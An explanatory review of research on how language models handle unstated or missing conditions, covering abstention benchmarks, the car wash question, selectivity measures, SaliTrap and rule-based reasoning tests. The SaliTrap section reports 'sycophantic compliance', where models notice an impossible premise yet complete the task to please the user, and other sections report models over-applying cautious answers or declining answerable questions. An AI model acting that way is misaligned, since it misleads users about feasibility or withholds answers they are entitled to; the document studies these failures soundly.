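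o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are *reasoning models*, which have had extra training to reason at length before answering. Except for o1, the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues tested did worse than the ordinary ones. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, made a cleaner comparison by testing two reasoning models against the ordinary models that they came from. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions, including one about the right dose of a drug for a dog whose weight the owner doesn't mention. The reasoning versions declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average.

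A likely cause is that training rewards reasoning models for correct final answers. If every training problem has an answer, a model never gains by declining to answer. Consistent with this, Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 models became worse at declining during the training stage that rewarded correct answers.

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their questions by deleting everything before the final question in GSM8K problems. The problem about Natalia's clips, for example, would only ask how many she sold. A model that had memorized the original could still answer 72, so some of the failures on these questions may come from memorization.

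Models do much better when the task tells them to look for a gap. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, removed one fact from each problem and had models choose which question to ask. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is how many she has now:

y = x₀ − x₁
x₁ = 1

The right choice is to ask for x₀, the number of eggs she started with. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o chose correctly 86.8% of the time, although it had objected to only 46.9% of Fan and colleagues' problems. The problems and answer formats differ, but the 40-point gap suggests that GPT-4o could often have identified the missing number if it had checked for one.

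The gap is harder to find in some problems. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 91% on the arithmetic but only 50% on logic puzzles and 42% on planning problems. The logic and planning problems have far more variables to choose from, about 40 on average compared with three or four in the arithmetic. Models can also miss the gap in problems they could solve if nothing were missing. A Gemini 2.0 model could solve a completed version of every logic puzzle but picked the right question for only 37% of them.

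### Noticing a gap and acting on it

Reasoning models often mention the gap and then answer anyway. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 problems with a deleted number and found that it expressed doubt about whether the problem was solvable in 95.5% of its responses. The doubt appeared by the second step on average, but the model declined to answer only 16.5% of the problems. The 95.5% may overstate how often the model recognized the gap, because even a passing doubt counted and there is no comparable figure for complete problems, where such models also tend to second-guess themselves.

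*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between noticing a problem and declining to answer. It used a stricter measure of noticing, which counted only responses that recognized that information was missing or ambiguous. On questions with missing information, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs recognized the problem 45% of the time and declined to answer 19% of the time. A Qwen3 reasoning model recognized it 53% of the time and declined 21% of the time. By this measure, most failures to decline happened because the model had not noticed the problem, including about two thirds of the first model's failures and 60% of the second's.

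Models do much better when warned that a problem may be unsolvable. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 1,102 unsolvable versions of 313 mathematics problems. With an ordinary prompt, the two best models recognized only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. When the prompt allowed them to say that a problem was unsolvable, all six did so much more often. Similar warnings hardly changed how schoolchildren answered problematic problems. The children may have had firmer beliefs about what their teachers wanted, though the tests are too different for a close comparison.

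Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, asked 83 adults whether arithmetic and commonsense questions were answerable. The adults identified the unanswerable ones at a rate well above chance, and better than any of the reasoning models in the study, which were all fairly small. The comparison favors the adults, who saw examples first and had "Not definitively answerable" as one of two options. The models' prompt mentioned that information might be missing, but the models had to point this out in their own words.

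### Why both abilities need testing together

Steve's planks show why a test needs more than one kind of problem. Suppose that one version gives their length, as before, and another says only that he has bought four planks. Here is how four ways of answering would fare:

| Way of answering | Length given (correct answer: 8) | Length missing (correct answer: impossible to say) |
|---|---|---|
| Fill every gap | 8, correct | Assumes a length, wrong |
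| Always object | "It depends on whether he can join the offcuts", wrong | Correct |
| Calculate if there are enough numbers, otherwise object | 10, wrong | Correct |
| Supply only what common sense settles | 8, correct | Correct |

A model that fills every gap would get full marks on a benchmark of only bus and plank problems. If every problem instead had a deleted premise, a model could get full marks by always objecting. Most benchmarks of unanswerable questions include answerable ones to prevent this. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives this as the reason AbstentionBench mixes the two. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) matches them more closely by making each unsolvable language puzzle from a solvable one with a single example deleted.

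These precautions don't detect a model that calculates whenever a problem has enough numbers. Fan and colleagues' solvable problems come from GSM8K and are nearly all standard, so such a model would do well on both halves of their test and still answer 10 to the planks problem. A test can detect it only if some of the answerable problems are problematic ones. Strohmaier and colleagues included both contextual and nonsensical problems, and their results suggest that o3 was better at supplying missing facts than at avoiding invented ones.

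The need to test models on both answerable and unanswerable questions is clearest when researchers train a model to object. Gu and colleagues taught models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and penalized them for declining answerable ones. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs went from declining 19% of the questions with missing information to declining 88%. Testing only on unanswerable questions would have missed that the model also began to decline 8% of the answerable ones, up from none, and that its accuracy on them fell from 92% to 87%.

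The studies also disagree about how a model should respond to an unanswerable question. Suppose a model points out that James's problem doesn't give the length of a sprint, then assumes 100 meters and answers 900. Strohmaier and colleagues accept a stated assumption as a way to repair a problem, but Fan and colleagues require the model to decline or ask. *FlowEdit* (2026) argues that when a problem's conditions conflict, a model should work out the answer under each consistent set of conditions rather than reject the problem. Similarly, "between 9 and 25 kilometers" is a more useful answer to the problem about Bruce and Alice than a refusal.

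A model can also be right to decline a problem but give the wrong reason, so *Abstain-R1* (2026) checks whether a model that declines also identifies the missing information. If Steve's problem didn't give the length of his planks, a model that declined because it didn't know the type of wood would fail this check.

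## The car wash question: unstated conditions in everyday advice

Everyday advice depends on unstated conditions, just as the example of Steve's planks does. In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kevin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car, and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home.

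The question quickly became a popular test of common sense in language models. But a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has noticed the condition, because a model that prefers the more cautious option will also say "drive". Researchers have since written pairs of questions where the condition holds in only one. On the best of these tests, all ten models applied a condition that didn't hold more often than they missed one that did.

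### What the question leaves out

The answer depends on two unstated rules:

Walk → ¬At(car, carWash)
¬At(car, carWash) → ¬Washed(car)

If the owner walks, the car will not be at the car wash, and if it is not there, it will not get washed. So walking defeats the purpose of the trip. The first rule is a default rule, since it fails if the car is already there or someone else drives it there. The answer "drive" also assumes that the owner would drive the dirty car, not another one.

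*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) connects the car wash question to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions must work out which facts an action leaves unchanged, and it has no general method for telling which unstated facts matter. Here, the relevant unstated fact is that a car stays where it is when its owner walks away.

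### 53 models and 10,000 people

Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through a single service, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 chose to walk. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied.

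Most of the wrong answers said that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the right answer, noting that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but it still recommended walking. Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving on its first attempt, but for a bad reason. It argued that walking burns calories, that producing food takes energy, and that walking therefore pollutes more than driving. In the next ten runs it made the same argument but concluded each time that the owner should walk.

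Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% of them chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better. Some people probably clicked without thinking, but for guessing to explain the whole result, 57% of the participants would have had to guess while everyone else chose "drive".

Others may have understood the question differently. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of requests for help, points out that an odd request can be a clue, since someone who describes an elaborate workaround for a simple problem may not have the obvious option. Similarly, asking whether to walk to a car wash slightly suggests that walking would do, because otherwise there would be no reason to ask. "Drive" is still the better answer, but the hint makes the question a less clean test than it looks.

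Opper has a commercial interest in the result, because Wunderlich's article recommends the company's tools for making models more reliable. But Opper has published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay said that the failing models were typically small or had "thinking" switched off. Some of Opper's results fit this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older lightweight model, was right every time, while Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice in ten tries. Because the test is a single question, these differences may have little to do with general ability.

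### Changing the distance

If a model understands that the car has to be there, the distance should not matter. A team of researchers tested this on seven open-weight models by varying the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car. They did not let the models write anything. They measured how probable each model considered the two possible answers:

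s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means the model favors walking over driving. A model that applied the condition would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. The table shows the shortest tested distance at which each model favored driving.

| Model | Car wash | Coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
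| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |

All seven models switched to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash than for the coffee shop, so the purpose of the trip affected their answers. At 10 meters, Qwen3-32B's score was 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, which correspond to odds of about 4,400 to 1 and 134 to 1 in favor of walking. The need for the car cut the odds by a factor of 33, but they still strongly favored walking. For six of the seven models, this need only changed the distance at which they switched to driving.

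The measure captures a model's initial preference, which may differ from its answer after some reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B favored walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometers away, which it presumably would not recommend in a full answer. GPT-OSS-120B favored driving to the car wash at every distance, but it answered correctly in only one of Opper's ten runs.

The team ran similar tests on six of the models with other unstated conditions. In one, the owner had to bring home a purchase too heavy to carry, and four of the six chose correctly at every distance. In another, a cheaper business could not provide the service needed, and five of the six chose correctly at every price. So even fairly small models can put an unstated condition ahead of a distance or price that favors the wrong answer, though they have particular trouble with the car wash question.

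### A benchmark of 500 prompts

The same researchers wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts, called HOB, to see how far the problem extends. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated condition rules out a tempting option. Another 141 are rewrites in which the condition no longer applies, and the rest are variants and controls. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. Their average accuracy on the prompts where the condition applies depended on its type:

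| Type of condition | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | A car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| A step or time window must be met | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| The place must offer the service | A gas station that does not repair tires | 83.9% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition of the action must hold | Driving on a flat tire | 93.3% |

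The car wash question therefore comes from the type that models find hardest, and it makes them look worse at unstated conditions than they generally are. Accuracy also varied most between models on this type, from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 19 scenarios, the researchers varied how tempting the wrong option was, for example by putting the car wash 50 meters, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70% when the wrong option was most tempting and 84% when it was least tempting.

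In the rewritten car wash prompt, the person only has to pick up a gift card from the counter, and the answer marked correct is to walk. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 89% of the time when a condition applied but 63% of the time on the rewrites. When a prompt counted as correct only if a model got it right in all ten attempts, 12 of the 14 models did worse on the rewrites, by up to 39 percentage points. Many of the correct answers on the original prompts may therefore have come from a general preference for the cautious option.

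But the gift card prompt changes the purpose of the trip and much of the wording, so something other than the missing condition could explain the drop. The rewrites differ from the originals by about ten words on average.

The grading was also uncertain, because the model that graded the answers, Qwen3-32B, had seen the marked answer and a description of the hidden condition. The researchers later tested whether such information biases a grader. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers that a simple program could also score, because each clearly chose one of two options. With a description of the condition, GPT-5.4 agreed with the program on all 360 answers to questions where the condition applied, but on only 25 of the 120 where it had been removed. Without the description, it agreed on all 480. A grader told that the sofa is too heavy to carry seems to mark "carry it" as wrong even when the question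 describes a light sofa.

HOB's own grades may not be as bad, because its grader received a note that the condition was gone, whereas the description in the grader test still contained the old condition for the altered questions. But two people who regraded a sample of HOB answers agreed with the grader least often on the rewrites, 87% and 75% of the time.

The researchers first described HOB in March 2026 and later revised their paper substantially. The first version emphasized that no model got more than 75% of the prompts right in all ten attempts, but the revision explains that this figure mixes prompts with and without a condition, so it does not measure how well models avoid the tempting answer. The first version also reported that the distance phrase affected the answer up to 38 times as much as the stated goal. In the revision, this ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model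 and on how the researchers altered the phrases. They treat it only as a rough ranking. The largest change is a new benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 much more closely matched pairs.

### Selectivity

The two versions of each CORE-100 question differ by a single fact and by at most two words in length. For example, one version of the car wash question could say that the car is at home, and the other that it is already at the car wash. Trained raters checked every pair, and at least four out of five had to prefer one option when the condition applied and the other when it did not. The balanced version of the argument task used the same idea, and BERT could no longer do well by relying on the word "not".

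The researchers measure two rates. Let pA be how often a model chooses the option that the condition requires when the condition applies. Let pR be how often it chooses that same option after the condition has been removed. *Selectivity* is the difference:

S = pA − pR

A model that always responds to the condition scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

There are two kinds of error. *Under-application* means missing a condition that applies, and its rate is UA = 1 − pA. *Over-application* means acting on a condition that is absent, and its rate is OA = pR. The average accuracy on the two versions, which the researchers call SBA, is:

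SBA = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2

We can now work out how much a test overstates a model's performance if it includes only questions where the condition applies. Such a test reports pA, so the overstatement is:

pA − SBA = pA − (pA + 1 − pR) / 2
= (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2
= (OA − UA) / 2

Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates the performance of any model that over-applies conditions more often than it misses them. Claude Opus 4.6 has a pA of 1.00 and a pR of 0.18, which give it a selectivity of 0.82 and an SBA of 0.91. Its perfect score on the usual test overstates its average accuracy by 0.09, half its pR. A model that always answers "drive" also has a pA of 1.00, so the car wash question alone could not distinguish it from Claude Opus 4.6. But its pR is also 1.00, so its selectivity is 0 and its SBA is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

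These are the results for ten models, which the researchers collected in July 2026, and for the raters:

| | pA | pR | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
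| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Ordinary accuracy overstates the performance of all ten models by about 0.04 to 0.11 and also changes their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by pA but fourth by selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 moves up from fifth to second. With 100 pairs, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

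The raters' score of 0.867 is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep. The raters also applied conditions where they weren't relevant more often than they missed relevant ones, so some of this tendency may be ordinary human caution. DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly as selective as the raters, so it is hard to argue that language models in general cannot handle unstated conditions.

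Selectivity weights both kinds of error equally, but they often are not equally serious for someone seeking advice. Driving 50 meters unnecessarily wastes very little, while walking to the car wash without the car wastes the whole trip. Someone seeking advice could therefore reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a condition, to DeepSeek R1, which had higher selectivity. Selectivity is better understood as a measure of whether the condition decides the model's answer.

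The models again did worst when an object had to be at the destination. On the 16 pairs of this type, their average pA was 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other type. GPT-5.4 scored 0.47 on these pairs and 1.00 on all the others, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on these 16 pairs.

In another version of each question, the researchers added a clause stating the condition. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.97 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.87 to 0.98. A control clause of similar length and structure hardly changed any model's accuracy. These models could evidently use the condition when it was stated, so most of their errors came from failing to supply it.

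Building the pairs also showed that many everyday conditions have exceptions. The researchers dropped a question about taking a watch to a jewelry store for a new battery, because many jewelry stores replace batteries. They dropped another that assumed household bleach was no use for a swimming pool, because people can use it there. Fifteen more scenarios failed the raters' check even after a rewrite. One of them has the same number as HOB's car wash scenario, so the researchers apparently could not turn the most famous question of this kind into a clear enough pair.

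Benchmarks without such pairs are harder to interpret. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 commonsense brainteasers in 20 categories. The best of eight leading models scored 80.3%, and the average on the hardest categories was 40%. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to rules of thumb that usually work, which is plausible given the distance tests. But it does not pair each brainteaser with a matching version in which the rule of thumb gives the right answer, so it cannot show whether a successful model understood the question or just tended to choose the less obvious option.

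### Tasks that cannot be done

In the car wash question, one of the two options works. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested models on tasks where nothing works as described. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests for a calculation or a plan, each with an impossible premise and about six distracting numbers. The right response is to point out the problem and stop, much as with the deleted-premise problems. These are the four types, with the share of traps that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided:

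| Type | Items | Example | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 195 | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 30.3% |
| Unsuitable environment | 164 | Using a compass in a very strong magnetic field | 45.7% |
| Time or physiology | 301 | Studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score of a past exam | 62.5% |
| Rules of an institution | 485 | Paying a supermarket with amusement park tokens | 63.1% |

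Overall, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30%.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because they kept only items that had already caused a failure. They tried each candidate item on one of four models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If the model spotted the trap, they rewrote the item to hide it better. This process made low scores almost certain and may have put the four models used for selection at a disadvantage compared with the other eight.

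The grading is also strict, because a response that identifies the trap early but still does the calculation counts as a failure. Wu and colleagues call this *sycophantic compliance*. In the supermarket example, the customer wants to pay for 280 yuan of goods and gets a 30 yuan discount. A helpful assistant might say that the store won't accept the tokens and that the bill is 250 yuan in cash, but a strict grader could object to the calculation. Sycophantic compliance made up 44% of GLM-5.1's responses and 33% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, avoided only 14.4% of SaliTrap's traps.

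Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the way the task is presented suppresses it. To test this, they took the cases of sycophantic compliance from four models, removed the task, and asked only whether the central premise was feasible. The models then rejected the premise in 90% to 97% of cases. When the researchers kept the original task and added a hint that it might be impossible, the rejection rate ranged from 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for GLM-5.1.

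This is weaker evidence than it seems. In every case of sycophantic compliance, the model had by definition already recognized the trap, so it is unsurprising that it could do so again. Retesting the cases where the model did the whole task without objecting, which made up 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, would have been more informative, but Wu and colleagues did not do this. Claude Opus 4.6 presumably knows that sand runs out of a funnel, but this experiment does not rule out gaps in knowledge on the less obvious items.

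SaliTrap also has no matching tasks that can be done, so a model that always objected would score well on it, as it would on a test made up only of deleted-premise problems.

### Do better prompts help?

Several studies report that a few extra instructions largely solve the problem. Jo ran the car wash question, with a distance of 100 meters, 20 times per prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no instructions, the model never said "drive". Having it describe the situation, task, action and result in turn, a job-interview scheme called STAR, raised its score from 0 to 85%. Facts about the owner alone, including that her car was parked in the driveway, raised the score from 0 to only 30%. All the instructions together, with some further background, raised it to 100%.

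STAR seems to have worked because the model wrote down the goal before choosing an answer, which supplied the missing condition. In all 17 correct responses, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there.

The improvement did not carry over to a realistic setting. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the same STAR instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 runs. When the instructions were placed inside a commercial interview-coaching product's longer prompt, accuracy fell to between 0% and 30%. That prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which seems to have made it answer before reasoning. One response began with "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash.

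Wu and colleagues also found large gains when they tried three short instructions on GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The share of traps avoided rose by 18 to 31 percentage points. The most effective instruction was to first check whether the task's physical requirements were met and, if not, to say so and stop. Part of the gain may come from the order to stop, because a model that sees the problem but would have complied to please the user now passes. But the models also noticed more traps. With the instruction, the share of cases in which GLM-5.1 did the whole task without objecting fell from 27% to 0.4%.

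On CORE-100, similar instructions achieved very little. The table shows how four of them changed selectivity:

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | −0.013 | +0.004 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| List the necessary conditions | +0.027 | −0.010 | −0.044 | −0.019 |
| Break the goal into steps or resources | +0.010 | +0.041 | −0.014 | −0.056 |
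| Imagine the most obvious resource is unavailable | +0.026 | −0.311 | +0.009 | −0.070 |

The researchers registered the 12 tests in the first three rows before running them. After correction for multiple tests, only one showed a significant change, the gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1.

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Suppose an instruction makes a model choose the cautious option ten percentage points more often, whether or not the condition applies. Both pA and pR rise by 0.10, so selectivity stays the same, but a test consisting only of car wash questions or traps shows a ten-point gain. Such a test would also miss the side effect of the last instruction in the table, which barely changed DeepSeek R1's accuracy when the condition applied but made the model act on absent conditions 31 percentage points more often. Similarly, Jayaweera and colleagues'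 axioms helped Llama recognize entailments but also led it to report more that were not there.

Jo did not test whether a model using STAR would still say "drive" if the car were already at the car wash. The model might well answer correctly, because a correct description of the task would no longer involve moving the car. Similarly, Wu and colleagues did not check whether their instructions made models object to tasks that were possible.

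The starting scores also differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began at 0% on Jo's question, while the four models in the CORE-100 tests began with a pA between 0.87 and 1.00. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 1.00 and could not improve. But high starting scores can't explain GPT-5.4's result. It missed about half of the cases where an object had to be at the destination, which are much like the car wash question, so it had plenty of room to improve on them. The four instructions barely helped on these cases, and none raised its overall pA by more than 0.004.

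Asking models to list the necessary conditions had mixed results on HOB. The first version of the HOB paper reported gains of 6 to 9 points, and the revision separates the results by whether a condition applied. GPT-5.4 improved by 11 points on prompts where a condition applied and by 12 on prompts where it did not. Llama 4 Scout gained 30 points on prompts where the condition did not apply but lost 10 on those where it did, which were the ones the instruction was meant to improve.

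*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) argues that prompting cannot repair the failure. It claims that a model represents the condition internally, but that this information does not reach the part of the computation that determines the answer. This would explain why Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B did so much better once the condition was stated. The paper proposes two checks. A simple classifier should be able to read from the model's internal state whether the condition applies. Copying in the internal state from a prompt that states the condition should also correct the answer, without changing answers to questions where the condition is absent. It is too early to say that no prompt can work, because the CORE-100 tests used one wording of each instruction on four models, and one combination of instruction and model did help.

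### Newer models and harder requests

The CORE-100 results date from July 2026, and the newest models in the SaliTrap tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came out in April. Stronger models have appeared since then and may do much better on both.

Asking language models the original question would reveal little, because it has become famous. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, told IBM Think that the example no longer works because "it's been learned". Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, found that 22 still chose to walk and 12 chose to drive, so her claim was premature. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive and explained that the dirty car would otherwise still be at home. This is the right reason, but it is one answer to a question that had been circulating online for months.

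HEARSAYBENCH, which appeared in October 2026, uses conditions that are much harder to guess. It has 400 first-person requests for help, based on situations in reports by the United Nations and human rights organizations. A refugee without papers, for example, might ask how to feed a family without mentioning the legal status that rules out the usual advice. Leading models asked to write such messages stated the condition, hid it too well for anyone to infer, or described the situation as an outsider would.

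Over-application could do harm here. Most people who ask how to treat a burn can see a doctor, and a model that assumed otherwise might not tell them to. A child in bonded labor might send almost the same message, and the model would have only small clues in the wording to tell them apart.

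## Benchmarks that state every rule

When a model gets the car wash question wrong, it may have failed to supply the unstated rule or made a mistake in applying it. A benchmark can rule out a missing rule by stating every rule in the text. PrOntoQA does this with its invented wumpuses, and RuleTaker, ProofWriter and ProofGrid also state all their rules. A wrong answer on such a problem must come from misreading or faulty deduction. But a right answer can still come from a shortcut, so a high score is good evidence of deduction only when the test also checks the steps. RULEBREAKERS instead tests whether a model recognizes when a well-known but unstated fact rules out a conclusion that the premises formally entail.

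### RuleTaker and the closed-world assumption

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) tested whether a language model could learn to apply rules written in English. To build their dataset, RuleTaker, a program generated random sets of up to 16 facts and 9 rules in logic, derived everything that followed from them, and turned the logic into simple sentences such as "Big people are rough". This rule is made up, so a model cannot get it from general knowledge.

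Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, extended the dataset and asked for a proof with each answer. One of their examples includes these sentences:

Facts: Charlie is blue. Charlie is big. Erin is young.
Rule 1: If someone is blue then they are kind.
Rule 2: Kind people are young.
Rule 3: If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
Rule 4: If someone is young and not kind then they are big.

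Is Charlie quiet? He is blue, so he is kind (rule 1). He is kind, so he is young (rule 2). He is big and young, so he is quiet (rule 3).

Erin's case depends on how we treat what the text leaves out. Under the *closed-world assumption*, any statement that cannot be proved is false. We cannot prove that Erin is kind, because only rule 1 could show it, and that rule requires her to be blue, which the text does not state. So she is not kind, which makes her big (rule 4) and therefore quiet (rule 3). Under the *open-world assumption*, a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved is unknown. Erin might be kind, so rule 4 does not apply and we cannot tell whether she is quiet.

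| Statement | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie is quiet | True | True |
| Erin is quiet | True | Unknown |
| Erin is quiet, if we add that she is blue | False | Unknown |

In the last row, the new fact makes Erin kind, so the closed-world proof that she is big no longer works. Because a new fact can overturn a closed-world conclusion, the closed-world assumption is useful for default rules. Clark and colleagues tested their models on a puzzle with the rule that a bird can fly if it is not abnormal. Under the closed-world assumption, a bird called Arthur can fly if nothing shows that he is abnormal. A classical solver would return "unknown", as it did for Tweety.

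The assumption that anything unprovable is false doesn't suit every text. Clark and colleagues give the example "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". Given only this sentence, most readers would draw no conclusion about whether the car works, but their model concludes that it doesn't, because the model cannot prove that the car has gas.

Even RuleTaker leaves one rule unstated. The closed-world assumption is not in the text of its problems, and models have to learn this convention of the exercise from the marked answers. A careful reader who saw only the text could reasonably answer "unknown" about Erin.

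### High scores and shortcuts

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on these problems, and it answered 99% of the test questions correctly. A version trained on proofs of up to three steps answered 97.6% of the five-step questions correctly.

Two further tests suggest that RoBERTa was not relying on deduction alone. In the first, Clark and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time from problems whose answer was "true". If the proof needed the deleted sentence, the answer should have changed to "false", but RoBERTa changed its answer in only 81% of about 20,500 such cases. It is unlikely to have supplied the missing sentence from general knowledge, since the sentences were random. In the second test, they replaced each word with a random one, using the same replacement wherever that word appeared, and retrained the model. The logic was unchanged, but accuracy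 fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. The model evidently needed its familiarity with English as well as the rules.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, 2022) studied such shortcuts more closely with BERT, the model that had learned to look for the word "not" in the argument task. Their problems used up to 30 adjectives, with rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and proofs took up to six steps. They first set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every problem, which showed that the model was large enough for the task.

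They then generated training problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picked facts and rules at random and worked out which adjectives followed. The "labels first" method decided at random which adjectives were true and then picked facts and rules that agreed. Both methods can produce any problem in the set, so a model that had learned to deduce should do well on both. These are BERT's scores:

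| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training BERT on both kinds of problem didn't solve this. It again scored well on test problems similar to its training problems, but fell to 55.2% on six-step problems generated by a slightly altered version of the labels-first method.

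One shortcut was using the number of rules to guess the answer, since a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of the rules-first problems with 80 rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of this pattern from the training data, accuracy on six-step labels-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

Removing every such pattern is impractical. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", where p is more than half. To balance them, we keep all the "false" ones, a share of 1 − p, and an equal number of "true" ones. Only 2(1 − p) of the problems remain, so to end up with as many as before we have to generate k times as many, where:

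k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and k is about 5. If we also fix the average length of the rules, p rises to 0.975 and k to 20. If we fix the number of rules too, p rises to 0.991 and k to about 56. A model can combine many more features than these three.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This is right if reasoning requires a method that works on every problem in the set. But the model trained on rules-first problems also solved 96% of the three-step problems from the other method, so it had learned something more useful than counting rules. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because BERT learned these patterns from hundreds of thousands of problems made by the same program, and a general-purpose model that has never trained on that program's output has less opportunity to learn them.

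Asking for a proof makes such shortcuts easier to detect. Tafjord and colleagues trained a larger model, with 11 billion parameters, to give an answer and a proof together. After training on proofs of up to three steps, it answered 93.7% of the five-step open-world questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%. A single wrong step made the whole proof count as wrong, but even allowing for this strict scoring, the answers alone would have greatly overstated how well the model reasoned. A second version, which derived one conclusion at a time and added it to the text before continuing, gave correct proofs for 86.4% of the same questions.

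### ProofGrid: proofs in abstract symbols

ProofGrid, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou introduced in 2025 and extended in 2026, grades only the reasoning. Its problems use symbols with no meaning, such as p and q, and a program checks every step of the model's proof. The proof language is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The 15 tasks include writing proofs, finding errors in them and filling in missing steps. The checker ignores minor slips in notation and identifies the first real error.

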